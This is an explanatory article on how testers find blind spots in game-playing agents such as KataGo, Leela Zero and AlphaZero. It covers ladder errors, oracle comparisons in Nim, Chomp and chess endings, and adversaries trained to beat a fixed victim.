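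moha had described this weakness in a reply to MikeKyle. A program can do well by treating every ladder as promising, because the search then examines each one and rejects those that fail. But this only works for ladders at or near the current position. Deeper in the tree, each position gets too few visits for the search to correct the policy. According to moha, Leela Zero's preference for ladders even oscillated for a time, probably depending on whether the latest games contained more ladder wins or losses.

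The remaining errors also affected real games. In the *Leela Zero progress thread*, a player who considered the program mostly superhuman wrote that even the 40-block networks sometimes still lost games because of ladders. Another player wrote that a common corner opening was enough to lead Leela Zero into a bad ladder. Both reports are impressions without a count of games, so they don't establish how often the errors occurred. The Leela Zero project stopped in 2021.

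### How the largest network reads a ladder

Interpretability research, which traces a network's output to parts of its internal computation, helps explain why Leela Zero's largest network succeeds in some cases and fails in others. One experiment used 50 pairs of boards, each with a ladder that Black could continue. The two boards in a pair were identical except that one had a ladder breaker. Without search, the 40-block network gave the ladder move an average probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one. (These are averages of the logarithm, converted back.)

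The experimenter then ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced some of its internal values with those from the matching board with a breaker. If *L* is the average logarithm of the ladder move's probability, the effect of a replacement is

$$\frac{L_{\text{replaced}} - L_{\text{no breaker}}}{L_{\text{breaker}} - L_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

The effect is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it accounts for the whole difference. The network has 256 channels, each a 19 by 19 grid of values that runs through all its blocks. Replacing a single channel in the first five blocks had an effect of 0.799, which corresponds to a probability of about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 0.157.

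This channel registers a breaker about as early as information from the stone can reach the ladder. But it responds almost the same way when the board has no ladder, so other parts of the network must recognise the ladder itself. It also handles only one of the four diagonal directions. The other three appear to have similar channels of their own, because a convolutional network does not automatically apply what it learns in one direction to the others. The network's judgement was much worse when the ladder was shorter or longer than the two lengths in the experiment. It had learned something more general than a list of positions, but less general than the rule human beginners learn.

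A network can work out the right answer internally and still output a wrong one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies chess puzzles that the middle layers of Leela Chess Zero's network solve but its final output gets wrong. Adjusting the network's internal values to weaken a learned preference for safe moves recovered the solution in most of these puzzles. Extra training data might help a network that cannot do a calculation, but if later layers override a correct answer, the tester should look for the cause of the override.

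### Miscounted liberties and a hand-built position

Wang and colleagues report that Go programs occasionally fail to detect that a player can capture a group on the next move. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human player would easily have judged correctly. Unlike ladders, these positions don't require reading many moves ahead.

A likely reason is that the number of liberties, the empty points next to a group, often doesn't decide a fight. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent cannot safely fill the other without first connecting some stones, the capture takes three moves instead of two. A network that learns to predict results will probably learn heuristics for the number of moves a capture takes, and these can fail on an unusual shape. A fair test should therefore measure whether the agent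 finds or prevents an immediate capture, which can be checked against the rules, and not whether some internal value equals the number of liberties.

Wang and colleagues also constructed a position to test long sequences of simple moves. Black has several columns of stones with gaps between them, and a large white group stands on the right. If White plays between two of the columns, Black must connect them immediately. Otherwise Black can connect any two columns. By following this rule, Black eventually joins all the columns, surrounds the white group and wins. When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost as Black 40% of the time.

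Wang and colleagues conjecture that Black's plan is hard for KataGo because the program must carry it out without a mistake over many moves. If the game required ten correct replies (an invented number) and the program found each with probability 0.95, it would win about 60% of the time, so a modest error rate per move could produce the result. The result also depends on the opponent. White's moves came from the same program, and an opponent that sought out positions KataGo misplays might win more often. Wang and colleagues say the position is quite unlike anything in a real game, so while it shows that KataGo could mishandle a problem that is simple for people, it gives no reason to expect the same failure in ordinary play.

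### Searching for bad positions automatically

People built or selected all of these positions by hand. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) automated the search in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They started from positions in recorded games, added one stone or one black and one white stone where the additions should make no difference, and checked whether the agent's judgement changed.

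Lan and colleagues use a 40-block KataGo network with 800 simulations a move as a judge, which they call the examiner. An added stone counts as meaningless if placing it changes the examiner's estimated win rate by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. They also allowed stones only inside territory that already belonged to one of the players, so that people could verify the examiner's results.

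Let *s* be the original position and *s′* the altered one. The agent estimates the win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, as *v*, and the examiner as *V*. An attack on the value estimate succeeds if

$$|v(s) - V(s)| \le 0.15 \quad \text{and} \quad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge 0.5$$

The agent must judge the original position roughly correctly but badly misjudge the altered one. In an attack on the choice of move, the agent must switch from a good move to one that lowers its win rate by at least 0.5, by the examiner's estimate, and the original move must still be good.

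A game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, too many for the examiner to check. Lan and colleagues first compared the agent's estimate for each altered position with the examiner's existing estimate for the original, which ruled out more than 99% of them. They counted an attack on a game as successful if they found at least one suitable position in it. These are their results for KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, with up to two added stones:

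| Simulations per move | Games with a successful attack on the value estimate | Games with a successful attack on the choice of move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

To check that the mistakes were as simple as they looked, Lan and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm all of the agent's bad moves as mistakes when it had used no search, but only 70% when it had used search, because the remaining errors were subtler.

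Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. The network's input includes the recent moves, so adding stones for both sides implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play such a move could make it resign instead. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way of steering an agent into the positions they found.

A finding by Lan and colleagues strengthens the objection. In one example, KataGo's network chose the right move again when it was given a different last move as input, with the same stones on the board. Lan and colleagues then averaged the policy over two orderings of the recent moves. This lowered the success rate of attacks on the network's choice of move, without search, from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. Part of the weakness therefore comes from the strange move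 history, but many attacks still worked.

The small amount of search is another limitation. Lan and colleagues call agents with 50 simulations superhuman, but Wang and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 128 visits for the 2022 KataGo network. The success rates were already falling at 50 simulations. The results apply most directly to people who use KataGo to analyse arbitrary positions with little search.

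The choice of examiner also limits what the method can find. An examiner that is the same kind of network with more search will expose errors that search corrects. If the examiner still makes the agent's error at 800 simulations, the method will count the wrong answer as correct.

### Computing the answer with ordinary code

Once testers understand a weakness precisely, they may be able to work around it with ordinary code. KataGo has a separate module that determines which stones a player can capture in a ladder, and the network receives the result as an extra input along with the stones on the board. Other code supplies liberty counts. Because the network receives these inputs for every position it evaluates, they are also available deep in the search tree, where Leela Zero's networks still had trouble. Wang and colleagues describe the ladder problem as solved in KataGo and the liberty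 problem as mitigated.

The original AlphaGo, which predates KataGo, already had two ladder inputs, one for captures and one for escapes. DeepMind (2017) emphasised that AlphaGo Zero used only the stones on the board as input, whereas earlier versions had included a few hand-engineered features. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo followed AlphaGo Zero in this, so their ladder errors resulted partly from a deliberate choice.

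Designers can add such inputs even when the training games come from a program that lacked them. The networks in *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) learned from two million Leela Zero games, with ladders and liberties computed as additional inputs. Players had earlier disagreed about whether the extra code would be worth adding. In the replies to MikeKyle, John Fairbairn expected little slowdown because only an atari would trigger the code, but Tryss answered that the program would have to run it for every atari in the search.

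Wang and colleagues point out that hand-written inputs only help with weaknesses that someone has already found and can describe in code. KataGo's liberty-count inputs did not protect it from losing cyclic groups, which are connected groups that form a loop. Wang and colleagues learned of this weakness only after training a program that exploited it.

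## Comparing an agent with perfect play

Lan and colleagues evaluated KataGo's moves using a KataGo network with more search, so they could miss any error common to both. An oracle avoids this problem because it is a program or table that gives the proven result of every legal move in a position. Oracles exist for some small games and for the endings of some large ones. With an oracle, a tester can count every move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, without first suspecting a particular weakness.

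The error rate still depends on which positions the tester chooses. Positions from the agent's own games mostly resemble its training data. A sample from all legally reachable positions includes some that self-play rarely visits, and a low training error guarantees little about how well the agent plays them. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it plays correctly in every legal position. A champion has zero exploitability, but it may still misplay positions that it always avoids.

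### How one heap decides a game of Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, one writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the 1s in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
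| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Every count is even, so the player to move loses against correct play. Any move changes one heap, which changes at least one of its binary digits and makes some count odd. The opponent can always make every count even again, and so eventually take the last counter.

If the heap of 7 had 5 counters, the twos column would contain a single 1, and the player to move would win by taking 2 from the heap of 3. The other three heaps are the same in both positions, so similarity to a familiar position is a poor guide to who wins. The network has to learn parity (whether a count is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples.

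Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The value network identified the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six. With seven heaps it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The agents' ratings against their own earlier versions still rose during training, though the seven-heap agent's eventually levelled off.

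The five-heap game starts from [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], where the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 9. The policy network gave that move 97.9%. If the first player instead takes 2 from the heap of 7, the opponent faces [1, 3, 5, 5, 9] and can win only by taking 7 from the last heap. The policy network gave 97.4% to taking 8, which loses, and more than 4 million simulations did not correct the mistake. The percentages that Zhou and Riis report imply that the winning move received one of the first 65,536 visits and about nine in total. The value network correctly evaluated taking 8 as a loss, which should have directed the search toward other moves. The single early visit to the winning move probably returned a poor value, so the search rarely tried that move again.

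This position is one bad move from the start of a game with only 3,840 positions. To test whether limited exploration was the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap agent's networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position and don't generalise. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, roughly double the policy network's, but their value estimates were no better than the value network's. In another test, each player could take counters only from their own heaps, so the best policy was to take one at a time. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training.

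Zhou and Riis conclude that parity is the main obstacle. The tests show that an agent can fail in a small game for reasons other than a shortage of data. Coverage of positions in training still matters when a network cannot learn a simple, correct rule that would apply to positions it has never seen. Without that rule, it needs to have seen something close to each position.

Riis (2024) proves in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot compute parity on arbitrarily large boards. He suggests adding the previous board to the input. If all the counts were even before the opponent's move, the network only needs to find what changed and restore the balance. In an experiment with 20 heaps and a million labelled examples, a network given both boards learned to do this, while one given only the current board did poorly. The remedy assumes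 that the previous position was balanced, so it would not enable the agent to play expertly from randomly chosen positions.

### Perfect games, imperfect positions

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) directly compared the two ways of choosing positions in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, using Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. A move takes one square along with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

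Their oracle for Chomp gives every position *s* a Grundy number:

$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{\,g(s') : s' \text{ is one move from } s\,\}$$

The mex of a set is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not in it. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when *g* = 0. If only the poisoned square is left, *g* = 0. With one extra square beside it, the player can move to that lost position, so *g* = 1. If there is one extra square to the right and one below, taking either leaves a position with *g* = 1, so the smallest missing number is 0 and the player to move loses. In any won position, the right move leaves the opponent with *g* = 0.

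On square boards, the first player has a simple strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves in one onto the other. The standard AlphaZero agent played this way in Kong and colleagues' sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where copying doesn't work, its first move was already a mistake.

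Kong and colleagues also trained a version with an auxiliary loss, an extra term that uses the oracle's answers during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} - \lambda \sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log p(a \mid s)$$

Here *p* is the policy network's probability for move *a*, *q* puts nearly all its weight on the oracle's best moves, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The games and the search stayed the same. For each setting, Kong and colleagues checked 60 full self-play games and a few dozen positions reached by playing random legal moves. They counted only positions where the oracle defines a best move.

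| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in own games | Correct moves in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Auxiliary loss | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Auxiliary loss | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
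| Connect Four | Auxiliary loss | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

On the 10×11 board, the agent with the auxiliary loss made no mistakes in its own 60 games but got 6 of the 35 sampled positions wrong. The first player never made a mistake in those games, so the second player never had a winning move to find, and the agent was tested only in positions that follow perfect play by the first player. A tester who looked only at the games would have concluded that the agent had solved Chomp on this board.

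The samples are small. If the 35 positions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 8% to 33%. The 9×10 agent seems to show the opposite pattern, with mistakes in its own games and none in the sample, but this could easily be chance. An agent that is right 95% of the time would get 34 out of 34 about once in six attempts.

Kong and colleagues also measured how often the recorded winner gives the value network a wrong training target. In the standard agent's Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of 814 positions that were lost under perfect play (14%), because the opponent failed to take advantage. For standard Chomp, the share was 3–4%.

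Adding recent boards to the input, as Riis had proposed for Nim, did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Chomp removes a whole region, so the change from one board to the next does not reveal a simple rule. The auxiliary loss helped, but it requires an oracle, which is already enough to play perfectly. The training runs were also short, with 7,000 games for each Chomp agent, so we can't tell from the standard agent's failures what longer training would achieve.

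### Chess endings

Chess programs have had far more training, and tables of perfect play exist for all chess endings with up to seven pieces. In 2021, Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on every three- and four-piece position in which a wrong move could change the result. They used a strong network and a weak one from early in the same training run. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, which have 20.6 million positions in total, gives these error rates:

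| Network | No search | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in every 29,000 positions. It made none in the three-piece endings. More training and more search both greatly reduced the number of mistakes.

The remaining errors were not spread evenly. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, a thesis that extends the study, Haque (2021) grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate. The network's error rate depended more on how many positions a group contained than on how long the win took, and smaller groups had higher error rates. This fits the coverage argument, but the group sizes come from the tables, and none of these studies counted how often each kind of position occurred in training.

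In some positions, search replaced the right move with a wrong one. In one, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% to 34.8%. The value network rated the position after the king move higher, 0.146 to 0.105, and the search chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations the tree became deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on the program played the pawn move. In another position, the policy was wrong, and so was the search until about 12,000 simulations.

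Haque concludes that search does worse than the policy alone when the value network is consistently wrong throughout the searched part of the tree. More visits then add more wrong values to the average, until some line reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

Errors become more common with more pieces. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, sampled 1% of the positions in six five-piece endings. In the ending with a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela Chess Zero's network without search made mistakes in 3.4% of won positions and 3.6% of drawn ones. With a queen and rook against a pawn, the network made 10,600 mistakes in won positions, about half of them when White was attacking Black's last pawn. Sadmine and colleagues note that human players usually don't miss the chance to capture it. Adding a search of 400 nodes removed most of the mistakes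 in the four-piece endings where they tested it.

### KataGo against exact Go solvers

Exact solvers for Go are much more limited. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used one that handles late endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate small fights. The solver calculates the value of each fight separately, then looks for a move that gains at least as much as any other. It searches the combined position only if it can't rank several candidates.

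Husna and Müller started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, and often only one or two moves are good enough. They also made a version of each problem with clearer boundaries between the fights. Two larger sets contain easier positions: 126 from perfect play of some of these problems, and 371 based on parts of one problem. These are the results for a strong 18-block KataGo network, averaged over five runs:

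| Positions | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58% | 74% |
| 22 modified problems | 62% | 77% |
| 126 from perfect games | 94% | 98% |
| 371 from parts of one problem | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of search visits ten times, to 102,400. A weak six-block network kept improving on the harder problems and reached about 60%, while the strong network improved at first and then got worse. They suggest that in several positions KataGo was finding the right move partly by chance.

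In one of the modified problems, KataGo correctly chose P9, one of four winning moves, after about 1,600 visits. With more search, its estimated value for P9 fell and it switched to C5, which loses. Its estimated win rates for the losing moves stayed high, so the search had little basis for distinguishing them from the winning ones. In one of the original problems, where K1 is the only winning move, KataGo chose three different losing moves in different searches and did not find a win for White even with more than 200,000 visits. The chess searches eventually reached positions that settled the question, but these Go searches did not.

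KataGo also played against the solver from the 126 positions, with 500 visits a move, and kept the win in 90.8% of them. This is lower than its success rate on single moves because one mistake is enough to lose a half-point game.

According to Husna and Müller, many of the errors involve long corridors of similar value, where KataGo often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less. These errors are real and repeatable, but the study did not test human players on the same problems, and some depend on very small differences. They therefore don't all count as blind spots, meaning mistakes that weaker players would avoid.

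Another kind of solver works on life-and-death problems, where it determines whether a group can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used programs that prove the answer and identify the part of the board that affects it. The best solver solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known Go book within five minutes each.

In two of the seven problems that Shih and colleagues analysed closely, the network guiding the solver gave values opposite to the correct ones. Both problems involve sacrifices related to *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays in the space those stones leave to capture stones in return. In one problem White can live, but after White's correct first move the network gave Black a value of 0.99, close to certain success. The search eventually lowered this to −0.95. Shih and colleagues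 suspect that such patterns were too rare in the training data, though they did not count them. The network was small and trained specifically for life-and-death problems, so its errors are not evidence about KataGo.

The solvers' answers also differed from the book's on two problems. In one, they found a second way to live that the book does not mention. In the other, the book rejects the solver's move because it secures less territory, but the solver only had to save the group. An oracle is exact only for the goal it was programmed with, which may differ from winning the game.

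### Where exact answers run out

Even on a 9×9 board, the best available reference for perfect play is a very large search. KataGo's 9×9 opening books store evaluations of millions of positions, but these are estimates, not proofs. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the new edition has about 70% more data than the 2024 one. Most opening lines that the old books rated as draws are still rated as draws, and no major line was refuted. However, the evaluations of some deeper positions changed from winning to losing.

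The post suggests finding the cause of such a reversal by opening both editions at a position where their evaluations differ, playing Black's moves from the edition that favours Black and White's from the one that favours White, and continuing until the tactic behind the difference appears. A tester could use the same method with any agent by comparing a short search with a long one, but the method would not reveal errors that occur in both searches.

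No oracle exists for full 19×19 Go. Slides from the University of Alberta (2024) state of the openings and middle games of Go and chess: "No human or computer knows what perfect play is". Testers therefore cannot sample positions from whole games of Go and measure how often KataGo is wrong. The endgame solver's method also does not apply to large fights between groups that are not yet safe, which is where KataGo loses its cyclic groups. The score of a finished game is still exact on the full board, so a tester can train an opponent that reaches a position and wins from it, which proves that KataGo misjudged the position.

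## Training an opponent to find unknown weaknesses

A tester can train an opponent solely to beat the agent without suspecting a particular weakness or knowing what perfect play is. The opponent may find mistakes that nobody thought to look for, and it has to reach them by legal moves from an empty board. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they trained such opponents.

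### The training procedure

Wang and colleagues call the agent under attack the victim and its trained opponent the adversary. The victim is fixed, so it never learns from its losses. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but cannot read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source Go program has at least this much access.

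Keeping the victim's policy fixed simplifies the learning problem because the victim's replies become part of the adversary's environment. Timbers and colleagues point out that the optimal strategy in this environment is a best response to the victim, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for it.

The training method, victim-play, changes the self-play loop as follows:

1. The adversary plays a game against the victim, with 600 visits for each of its own moves.
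2. The program scores the final board by the rules.
3. The training process keeps only the positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the adversary should learn to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
4. The adversary's policy network moves towards its search's choices, and its value network towards the result of the game.

The adversary's value network therefore learns to estimate the result against this particular victim, unlike in self-play. A position that is lost under perfect play gets a high value if the victim usually misplays it. The adversary has its own network, so it does not necessarily share the victim's errors.

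Wang and colleagues started the adversary from random weights because their own restrictions prevented them from copying the victim's weights, and because they expected a random start to encourage exploration. A copy might have just become a stronger Go player. The adversary's network has 6 blocks and the victim's has 40, so evaluating the adversary's network once takes about 1/48 of the computation needed for the victim's.

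A randomly initialized network loses nearly every game against a strong program, so it learns almost nothing from the results alone. KataGo's additional training targets help because, even from a lost game, the network can learn to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end.

Wang and colleagues judge an attack by how much computation it uses as well as by its win rate. Otherwise an attacker could win by training KataGo for longer than the victim was trained, or by letting it search more, without finding any particular weakness.

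### Predicting the victim's replies

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the searching program does. That is reasonable in self-play, but the search can miss moves that would beat a different opponent. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds one particular reply, and the adversary's network rates that reply highly. An ordinary search soon rejects the move. But if the victim plays without search and its policy network gives the reply a probability of only 1%, the move works 99% of the time.

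Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search and named the result Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS (MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, the usual name for the search in these programs). When it is the adversary's turn in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest value of the usual formula. When it is the victim's turn in position *s*, the simplest variant draws a move *m* at random from the victim's own policy:

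$$m \sim \mathbf{p}_{\text{victim}}(s)$$

The visit counts and average values exclude positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended there. This is presumably because the adversary's network trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn, so its estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable.

The variants differ in how accurately they predict the victim:

| Variant | How the search chooses the victim's reply | Cost |
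|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S ("sample") | Draws it from the victim's policy network | One evaluation of the victim's network for each new position where it is to move |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Does the same, but averages the policy over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does | Up to 8 times as much for simulating the victim |
| A-MCTS-R ("recursive") | Runs a new search on the victim's behalf | Multiplied by the number of visits the victim uses |
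| A-MCTS-VM ("victim model") | Draws it from a copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict the victim's moves against this adversary | The same as A-MCTS-S during play, plus the extra training; requires the victim's weights |

A-MCTS-S perfectly predicts a victim that plays without search, apart from that averaging, but it underestimates one that searches. A-MCTS-R can correct this but needs far more computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could require about 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with A-MCTS-S, even against victims that searched.

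This low-compute model worked surprisingly well, and the more faithful S++ did no better. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help and may have hurt. If the victim makes the same mistake with and without search, a model of its policy without search is accurate enough for the adversary to plan with.

In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits a move, an adversary using the A-MCTS-S++ approximation lost nine. A Go expert on the team found that it had made a losing mistake in a winning position in five of them. Wang and colleagues went back to the last winning position in each of those five games and ran A-MCTS-R. It found the right move in two positions by simulating 10 visits for the victim, and in the other three with 100, 10,000 and 100,000. At 100 simulated visits, the adversary uses about 60,000 extra visits on a move, which is small compared with the victim's million.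 Wang and colleagues recommend this partial simulation for future attacks on victims that use a lot of search.

### Raising the victim's strength

Even with these aids, a random network has little chance of learning from games against the final KataGo. The adversary therefore trained against a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength. The weaker victims were checkpoints (saved networks) that KataGo's developers had published from its whole training history.

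The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages. It began with an early six-block checkpoint without search and went through ten later checkpoints, ending with the 2022 KataGo network. After that, the network stayed the same and its search grew, mostly by doubling, from 2 visits a move to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next stage once it won more than half its games, or more than 75% from the 2-visit stage onwards.

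The checkpoints in a curriculum may differ in their weaknesses as well as in their playing strength. When Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against an earlier 20-block checkpoint and another against the 2022 network, each did better against the network it had trained on, even though the 2022 network was stronger. An adversary may therefore learn things early in the curriculum that are useless later, so the tester has to evaluate it against the final victim.

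### Approximate best responses to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method and tested it on AlphaZero. They designed their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, to also work in games with hidden information, such as poker. In Go, which has no hidden information, it searches the game tree using the victim's policy network to model the victim's replies, much like A-MCTS-S.

The method was first tested on games small enough to calculate the exact best response. Against players that chose moves at random, the learned opponent achieved at least 95% of the possible gain in most of these games. Against near-equilibrium strategies in small card games and pursuit games, it achieved 94.9% to 99.9% of the possible gain. The attacks on KataGo in full-size Go were not checked this way.

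Timbers and colleagues then attacked two versions of AlphaZero, each using 800 simulations a move. One version had learned its value estimates from final results, as usual, and the other from its own estimates 25 steps later in the game. The usual version won 23.25% of its games against the other. But the trained opponent beat the usual version in roughly 20% of games and the other version in about 40%, so the version that was stronger head to head was easier to exploit.

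The win rates from those first attacks greatly understated the weakness. When Timbers and colleagues added a curriculum from 1 to 800 simulations, the win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the underlying graph as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations.

A win rate also gives a lower bound on exploitability. The values of the game for Black and White cancel out, so if an adversary wins a fraction *w* of its games, half of them with each colour, then

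$$\text{exploitability} \ge w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1$$

The maximum is 1. A win rate of 65% gives a bound of 0.3, and 90% gives 0.8. Rates of 20% and 40% give negative bounds, which are uninformative because a copy of the victim would already win half the games. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the victim is safe. An attack with a different curriculum, more training or a better model of the victim may still succeed.

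The attack on AlphaZero also took a lot of hardware. Each experiment needed about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play the games and four older ones to train the network. The victim's strength is also unclear, because it was a private program that had never played a person. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. They chose KataGo partly because they could test it at levels of search where it was clearly superhuman.

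Testers can also search for bad starting situations instead of training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies a method called MADRID to TiZero, an agent that plays a football video game. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups situations by which cell the ball is in. It repeatedly alters stored situations and keeps those where TiZero does worst compared with a reference agent. This finds weaknesses in many parts of the pitch, whereas a trained adversary tends to settle on one exploit that works. But the tester must be able to start play from any situation, and an opponent in a real match might never be able to create the situations the method finds. Lan and colleagues' altered Go positions have the same limitation.

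### The pass-adversary

The first weakness Wang and colleagues found was in KataGo's decision about when to stop playing. Their pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train that network.

In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far ahead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, but KataGo gets nothing for the empty areas that also touch the adversary's scattered stones, because it never captured those stones.

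In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its winning chances at above 99.5% and on average predicted that it would win by 134.5 points. In fact, it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted these results almost perfectly from the same kind of inputs, so a neural network can learn to predict them.

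Many Go players thought this attack merely exploited a scoring convention. Human players would count the scattered stones as dead, and KataGo would win easily. On this view, KataGo was right to pass when it did.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules on which it had trained. They had switched off the optional features that make it pass in a more human way, and the network receives the current rules as an input. The rules were also less strict than the original Tromp-Taylor version, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, because they exempt dead stones in pass-alive territory. But KataGo's large areas did not qualify as pass-alive.

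The reply shows that passing was a real mistake under the rules of the match. But KataGo's developer estimated that games under these rules made up only "a few %" of its training data, or as much as 10–20% counting rule sets whose differences should not matter here. The attack therefore reveals little about how well KataGo handles fights on the board.

It also provides little evidence about superhuman play. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits a move. A-MCTS-R raised this to 88%, but the rate fell to 8% when KataGo used 16 visits, and the attack failed from 32 visits on. The first announcement, the workshop paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), had reported a much stronger result, a win rate of over 50% against KataGo with nearly superhuman search.

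Simple scripts could exploit part of the same weakness. One that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network playing without search. The same script won every game against the older 20-block checkpoint, and so did one that played completely random legal moves. Neither script worked well once the victim searched with 4 visits per move. A tester should therefore try a few simple scripts before training an opponent.

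### Blocking the pass and attacking again

Wang and colleagues then removed the weakness by hand. Their pass-alive defence allows KataGo to pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. It also prevents KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it could fill in its own eyes and lose its stones.

The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended network, which confirms that its wins had depended on the pass. The defence hardly affected the network's strength in ordinary play. The defended network won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

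The defence introduced a weakness of its own. In a stand-off called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Players should leave the area alone and pass if they have no other moves. In one such position, KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. The defended version cannot pass, so it plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. This adversary repeatedly steered games into seki but lost to the undefended KataGo. A successful attack may therefore exploit a flaw in the tester's patch rather than in the original agent, so they also tested their later adversary with the defence switched off.

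The main purpose of the defence was to steer the learning away from passing. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, explains that the team did not want new adversaries to get stuck on an exploit that stops working with a little search. They repeated the whole procedure against the defended victim, from a random start and with the longer curriculum. This produced the cyclic-adversary, which wins by capturing cyclic groups.

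These are its results against the 2022 KataGo network, with 600 visits a move for the adversary:

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass-alive defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| No search | Off | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | On | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 | Off | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | Off | 82% of 50 |
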